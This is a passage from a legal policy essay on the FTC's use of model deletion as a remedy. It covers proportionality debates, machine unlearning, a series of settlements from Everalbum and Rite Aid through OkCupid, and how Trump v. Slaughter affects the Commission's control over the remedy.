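Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, argues that model deletion should survive *AMG* because it controls the future use of a model and takes no money, so it is not disgorgement in the traditional sense, even though it is often called "algorithmic disgorgement". *AMG* also applies less directly to the Everalbum and Cambridge Analytica orders than it would to a court injunction, since the Commission issued them itself under section 5.

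This defense doesn't fit well with Slaughter's reasoning. If the purpose of deletion is to take away what a company gained by breaking the law, it looks like a penalty, or at least like the kind of remedy the Court had just restricted. The FTC could better defend deletion as an injunction by showing what harm the model would cause if it stayed in use. That is fairly easy when a model can reveal private information from its training data, but harder when the model does nothing harmful and the only complaint is how the company built it.

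No court had ruled on the question when Wilf-Townsend's article appeared in 2025. If the FTC asked a court for such an order under section 13(b), he expects the judge would weigh both sides' interests and the public interest. The Copyright Act gives plaintiffs another possible route, because it allows but does not require courts to order the destruction of articles used to make infringing copies.

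Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell, suggests that Chopra and Slaughter may have been building a replacement for the remedies the FTC was losing. The FTC had already issued the Cambridge Analytica order and proposed the Everalbum one when the Court decided *AMG*, so the decision may help explain why the agency kept using model deletion, but not why it started.

### When only a little of the data is illegal

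The moral case for deletion is that letting a company keep a model built on photos it had no proper consent to use is much like letting it keep the gains of misconduct, as the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* argued. Deletion also spares enforcers from putting a dollar value on lost privacy, which courts find difficult.

But the words "in whole or in part" mean that a company could have to delete a model because of a single improperly used photo. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. He thinks it was reasonable for Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum, whose specialized models seem to have depended heavily on the data at issue. Large language models are different. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. By Wilf-Townsend's calculation, the complete works of Shakespeare would make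 up about 0.000009 percent of that. If using them had been unlawful, the rule would still require OpenAI to delete GPT-4.

Suppose a company trains a face recognition model worth $50 million on ten million photos, and it obtained 100,000 of them, or 1 percent, by breaking a privacy promise. If every photo contributed equally, the illegal ones would account for $500,000 of the model's value, and deleting the model would destroy a hundred times as much. In practice, the photos would not contribute equally. The illegal ones may have added almost nothing if the company had many similar photos, or millions of dollars if they were its only photos of elderly people and customers would not have bought the product without them.

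The company might lose less than the full $50 million, however, because it could train a new model on the other 9.9 million photos. If retraining and lost sales cost $5 million, the order would cost ten times what the company gained from the violation. That could still be justified as deterrence, because if the FTC catches only one such company in ten, the loss must be ten times the gain to cancel the expected profit.

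The cost of retraining depends on the model, not on how serious the violation was. If a model cost $500 million to replace, deleting it over the same $500,000 gain would cause a loss a thousand times as large as the gain. Wilf-Townsend accepts that penalties may exceed the harm when violations are hard to detect, but he argues that they must still bear some relation to the harm.

Wilf-Townsend proposes that a judge first roughly estimate the model's value and how much of it comes from the illegal data. The judge would then consider how culpable the company was, who would suffer from deletion, and whether a milder remedy would work. Kaminski objects that this brings back the valuation problem that deletion was supposed to avoid. Wilf-Townsend answers that rough estimates are often enough. Nobody needs an exact figure to see that one novel contributes little to GPT-4, or that Cambridge Analytica's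 algorithm depended on the Facebook data. His test gives less guidance when illegal data make up, say, a fifth of the total.

Keeping the remedy proportionate to the harm matters more once private plaintiffs can ask for deletion. The FTC can decline to seek it in a trivial case, but a blogger whose 500-word post ended up in a training set has no reason to show the same restraint. The blogger could threaten the company's main product and demand a settlement far larger than the harm. States and private lawyers are already considering such remedies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a guide for lawsuits over social media and chatbots, includes data deletion and disgorgement among its recommendations.

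Tiffany Li, a legal scholar who has proposed writing algorithmic destruction into privacy law, has also warned that it could hurt smaller companies. A large developer may be able to pay for retraining when a small one cannot. Judges could consider this if they treat deletion as a discretionary remedy, but the FTC's orders so far contain no test for it.

### Customers, suppliers and harms from lawful data

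Christina Lee of George Washington University Law School argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that model deletion is often an inappropriate remedy. According to Jotwell's summary, one of her reasons is that several companies may contribute to one AI product. A data broker might trick people into handing over their photos, then sell the photos to a developer who does not know about the deception. An order against the developer would destroy its model, and perhaps a hospital's software built on it, while the broker kept the payment.

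A deletion order can also miss copies of a model. The Everalbum order covered the company, its successors, and people who acted with it and knew of the order. It did not expressly require the company to recover models that customers might already have installed. The FTC could address this by requiring a company to notify its customers, and it could allow time for a replacement where sudden deletion would be dangerous. Extending orders to customers makes deletion more complete, but it also puts more of the burden on people who did nothing wrong.

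Model deletion is also limited because illegal data collection causes only some of the harms Slaughter describes. The bias of the health-care tool and the unreliability of emotion recognition, for example, do not depend on how a company obtained its data. Under its order, Everalbum could build a new model from properly obtained photos without showing that the model worked equally well for everyone.

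Lee responds by separating two remedies that the FTC has put under one name. Deleting a model because its training data was illegal resembles disgorgement, while deleting it because its use causes harm resembles a product recall and need not depend on where the data came from. The FTC moved in this direction in its later case against Rite Aid.

Recalls also vary in severity, from warning labels and minor repairs to refunds and an end to production. For the health-care tool, the sensible order would have been a repair, which would have kept a useful service running. Lee still accepts deletion where the offense is egregious or the potential harm is great.

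### Checking that a model is gone

A promise to delete data may not be enough, as the Cambridge Analytica case shows. After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that the firm, its affiliates and Kogan delete the data. Kogan and an affiliate certified that they had, but Phillips noted that other people or companies still had copies.

An FTC order has stronger safeguards than Facebook's demand did. Everalbum's statements were under oath, and the FTC could request records on ten days' notice and interview staff who agreed. The public learned much less from the company's compliance report, which the FTC agreed to publish at the World Privacy Forum's request, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. Paravision wrote only one sentence about deletion, stating that it had submitted the required statements on time.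 It did not list the deleted models or explain how engineers had identified them.

It can be difficult to identify which models an order covers. A company might use an old model to label a million new photos and then train a second model on those labels. The second model would never process the original photos, but it would learn from the output of a model that had. The Cambridge Analytica order covered anything that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data, which seems broad enough to include the second model. The Everalbum order covered models developed "using" the biometric information, and a company could argue that the second model was not developed that way.

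Reliable records of which data and earlier models went into each new model would help, because without them even an honest company may not know what it has to delete.

### Retraining and machine unlearning

Retraining from scratch on lawful data gives the most certain result, because the new model is never trained on the illegal data. It is also expensive, since even if only 1 percent of the photos are illegal, the company has to repeat its training on the other 99 percent. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data without starting again, ideally leaving a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on that data.

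A developer can make exact unlearning possible by planning ahead, for example by dividing its data into 100 parts, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' predictions. If all the illegal photos were in one part, the developer would have to retrain only one model, using about 1 percent of the original computation. It would have to retrain all 100 if the photos were spread across every part. Models trained on small parts of the data may also be less accurate than a single model trained on everything.

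For large models, developers usually have to rely on approximate methods. They adjust the finished model until it performs worse on the unwanted material and about as well as before on everything else. This takes much less computing than retraining, but it is hard to confirm that the material is gone. A model may stop repeating a piece of information and still contain it, and researchers have recovered supposedly removed material with a small amount of further training. A company could therefore pass a test of the model's answers without having removed what the FTC wanted deleted.

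Wilf-Townsend includes unlearning and output filters among the milder alternatives a court should consider. They make the most sense when a model's output causes the harm. If a chatbot repeats someone's private messages, blocking those messages may prevent most of the damage. But what Everalbum gained from the photos was a general ability to tell faces apart, so there was no particular output to block.

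Neither unlearning nor deletion would take back the money a company had already earned from a better product. Deletion stops future profits from the model, but recovering past profits requires a monetary remedy, which *AMG* made harder for the FTC to obtain.

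## Model deletion in FTC orders after Everalbum

Between 2022 and 2024, the FTC included model deletion in settlements over children's data, home-security video, face recognition in stores, and the sale of browsing and location records. Everalbum had broken promises about its own service, but the later cases extended the remedy to companies that had collected children's data without parental consent, and then to one whose offense was how it used a system. Several of these settlements also required payment, which the Everalbum order did not.

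| Company | Main allegation | Must existing models go? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data without parental consent | Yes | $1.5 million |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Did the same through schools and used the data for advertising | Yes | $6 million, suspended |
| Amazon (Alexa), 2023 | Kept voice and location data that users had asked it to delete | No | $25 million |
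| Ring, 2023 | Let staff watch private videos and trained algorithms on them | Yes, unless technically infeasible | $5.8 million |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used untested face recognition on shoppers | Yes | None |
| X-Mode/Outlogic, 2024 | Sold sensitive location data | Yes, with exceptions | None |
| Avast, 2024 | Sold browsing records | Yes | $16.5 million |

### Children's data

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. According to the FTC, the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13 so they could join without a parent. Hundreds later corrected their birth dates and still kept their accounts. WW also held children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion. These practices violated the rule issued under COPPA, the children's privacy law, so the FTC did not have to prove that WW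 had misled anyone. COPPA also allows a civil penalty for a first violation.

The order gave WW 90 days to destroy any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with children's data from Kurbo and to confirm this under oath, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022). The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* calls the order the first use of the remedy in a children's privacy case. All five commissioners voted to bring the case, so the remedy then had support in both parties. Its practical effect is less clear because, as JD Supra's *No Time to Weight and Watch* points out, nothing indicated which algorithms WW would have to delete, or whether there were any.

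The same doubt applies to Edmodo, which ran online classrooms. The FTC alleged that Edmodo relied on schools to obtain parents' consent without giving the schools the information they needed, and then used students' data for advertising. Edmodo had to delete models built on data collected without proper consent from parents or authorization from schools. But it had suspended its US service during the investigation and could not pay the $6 million penalty, so deletion probably had little effect on its business.

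### Two settlements with Amazon companies

On the same day in May 2023, the FTC announced two settlements that treated trained models in opposite ways. One concerned Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, and the other concerned Ring, Amazon's home camera subsidiary.

Amazon had told Alexa users that they could delete their voice recordings and location data. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept some of this data for years, including transcripts of children's speech after parents had asked for deletion, and used it to improve Alexa. Children speak differently from adults, which made their recordings especially useful for training. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) required Amazon to pay $25 million and delete the data, and barred it from using the data afterwards to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models.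 But the order let Amazon keep using any data product it had created before it processed the deletion.

Ring had allowed any employee or contractor to watch customers' videos. One employee viewed thousands of recordings of women in bedrooms and bathrooms over several months, according to the FTC. Ring also had staff review videos to train algorithms, relying on a broad clause in its terms of service for permission. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required it to destroy:

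- recordings from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed and annotated for research
- face embeddings collected before that date
- any models or algorithms that Ring could reasonably identify as developed, even in part, from that review.

Ring could keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible", but its chief executive had to name the model and explain under oath why it couldn't be deleted. The Everalbum order had no such exception. Erasing a file is easy, so the exception presumably concerns models that Ring had built into larger systems.

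The difference may be because Alexa's users had agreed to the recording and objected to how long Amazon kept it, whereas Ring's customers had never properly agreed to the review. It may also have mattered that the unlawfully kept recordings were probably a small part of Alexa's training data. Even so, the complaint described a company improving its product with data it had no right to keep, which is the situation in Slaughter's paragraph on disgorgement. She was still a commissioner, and the commission approved the settlement unanimously.

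### Rite Aid's face recognition

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. It did not tell shoppers, so it had made them no promise about the technology that it could break. The FTC (2023) charged this as an unfair practice, in a complaint that closely matches what Slaughter had called failure to test.

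Rite Aid built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, mostly from security-camera stills and phone photos, many of them blurred or badly lit. Software checked in-store camera images of everyone who entered against the list and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold, employees received an alert on their phones, usually without the score, so they could not tell a strong match from a marginal one. Most entries came with an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

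The company never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the system, although the contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. It ran a pilot without measuring false matches. When it changed vendors, it again obtained no evidence that the product worked. The only risk listed in an internal presentation in favor of expanding the program was how the media and customers would react.

Rite Aid could have found the problem by looking at its own alerts. In one five-day period, a single watchlist photo set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the suspect. More than 2,000 alerts came so soon before or after an alert for the same person in a distant city that one person could hardly have caused both. The second vendor's software let employees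 mark an alert as a "Bad Match," but they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts, and Rite Aid did not require them to.

The system's false matches harmed people. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl after one such match, and her mother missed work because the child was so distressed. In another case, employees called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her with a photo that they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair."

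The evidence that errors fell more heavily on some groups is less direct. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Shoppers in Black, Asian and Latino areas were therefore more likely to encounter the system. Alerts were also more likely to have low confidence scores in stores in mainly Black or Asian areas and for people with typically feminine names. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong, but Rite Aid did not record outcomes, so it could not calculate an error rate for each group.

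An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the bias in the health-care tool that Slaughter's paper describes, but it would probably have been enough to stop Rite Aid's program.

The settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC, the company must also delete its images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. The agency's business guidance says the deletion covers "any data, models, or algorithms derived" from the images. Before using another automated biometric system, Rite Aid must have solid proof that it is accurate. It must also notify people it adds to a watchlist and shut the system down if errors put consumers at risk. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy, and the FTC announced no payment.

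Unlike the rest of the order, the deletion clause still depends on where the data came from. The technology belonged to Rite Aid's vendors, and if they had trained it on other people's photos, the clause would not stop them from selling it to another chain. The ban and the duty to test dealt with the harm more directly, and they resemble Lee's product recall more than disgorgement.

### Browsing and location records

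In 2024 the FTC applied the remedy to companies that sold data. Avast made antivirus software and browser extensions that collected users' browsing records, and its subsidiary Jumpshot sold the records to more than 100 other companies. Avast had falsely claimed that it shared the data only in aggregated form, according to WilmerHale's *FTC’s Enforcement Action Against Avast Signals Increased Focus on Consumer Web Data* (2024). WilmerHale also calls the $16.5 million payment the highest for a first privacy violation under section 5. The FTC announced that its final order required Avast to delete the records transferred to Jumpshot and any products or algorithms derived from them. When it proposed the settlement, the FTC had listed this term as "Data and Model Deletion" and described it as covering what Jumpshot itself had derived, which did not include models that buyers had trained on the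 records.

X-Mode, a location-data broker later renamed Outlogic, did not remove sensitive places from the raw data it sold until May 2023, according to the FTC. It also grouped devices by visits to certain health-care providers so that advertisers could reach the devices' owners. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces Proposed Consent Orders Related to Location Data* reports that the company had to destroy its old location data and any models built from them, but could keep data if consumers consented or if it made the data anonymous or non-sensitive.

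How much a broker has to delete can therefore depend on what counts as sensitive, and commissioners disagreed about that. In a statement published with the FTC's notice of its settlement with another broker, Mobilewalla, one commissioner complained that the Commission's list included political protests but left out gun ownership, and called such choices arbitrary or political.

In January 2025, the FTC announced a case against General Motors over location and driving data from cars. The main term was a five-year ban on giving the data to consumer reporting agencies.

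### OkCupid and the change of course

The Commission's first section 5 privacy case under Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025, had much in common with Everalbum. In 2014 the dating app OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos, along with location and demographic data, to Clarifai, a face recognition company. PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup* reports that this contradicted OkCupid's privacy policy. An OkCupid founder had invested in Clarifai, which was not OkCupid's service provider, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice*. OkCupid placed no contractual limits on Clarifai's use of the photos.

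The FTC announced the settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas on March 30, 2026. The settlement bars them from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data, as Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) describes, and requires ten years of compliance reporting. It did not require them to pay or delete anything. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the order also left out the compliance program and user notices that many earlier privacy orders had required.

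In both cases a consumer app broke a privacy promise, and users' photos went into face recognition technology for other businesses. The deception was more closely tied to training at OkCupid than at Everalbum, because OkCupid broke its promise by giving the photos to Clarifai, an AI developer. But OkCupid did not own the resulting model, as Everalbum had. An order to delete OkCupid's models would have left Clarifai's in place, and the FTC had not charged Clarifai.

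The FTC could still have told OkCupid to ask Clarifai for deletion, as it had told Rite Aid to direct third parties to delete their copies. Without a contract, Clarifai might have been free to refuse, but asking would have taken OkCupid almost no effort.

Mark Meador, a Republican commissioner, said at a conference on the day of the settlement that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. He added that all options remained on the table, that the FTC was not trying to tell everyone how to run their business, and that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". That standard would still allow deletion in a case like Cambridge Analytica's, where the illegal data were central to the algorithm. It gives the FTC a reason not to order deletion from a company that no longer controls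 the model, but it does not explain why OkCupid had no duty to notify its users.

Critics focused on the lack of a penalty. In a post quoted by Townhall, Douglas Farrar wrote that the penalty was "A promise not to do it again". Lorrie Cranor, director of the security and privacy institute CyLab, also criticized the lack of a payment and raised concerns about gaps in federal data protection, according to Ground News' *OkCupid, Match Pay No Fine for Sharing User Photos*. As in Everalbum, the FTC could not have imposed a civil penalty for a first violation, but it could have negotiated a payment, as it did with Avast. In August, the FTC (2026) finalized orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 for deceiving customers about an "active listening" marketing service that supposedly used AI.

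Clarifai nevertheless certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Public attention seems to have achieved roughly what a deletion order would have required. But the deletion came twelve years after the transfer, when a face recognition model from 2014 would have had little commercial value. Because no FTC order covers the deletion, the agency cannot use the OkCupid settlement to inspect Clarifai's records or penalize the company if a copy turns up.

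### Control of the Commission

President Trump dismissed Slaughter in March 2025, before her term ended. She challenged the dismissal, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may remove FTC commissioners at will. Previously a president could choose the chair and fill vacancies but needed a cause such as neglect of duty to remove a commissioner, so a majority could outlast an election. The commissioners decide case by case whether to demand model deletion, so a president can now quickly stop or revive its use by replacing those who disagree. Companies already under deletion orders remain bound by them, but a new majority can agree to modify an order, as the Commission did with Passport's in August 2026.
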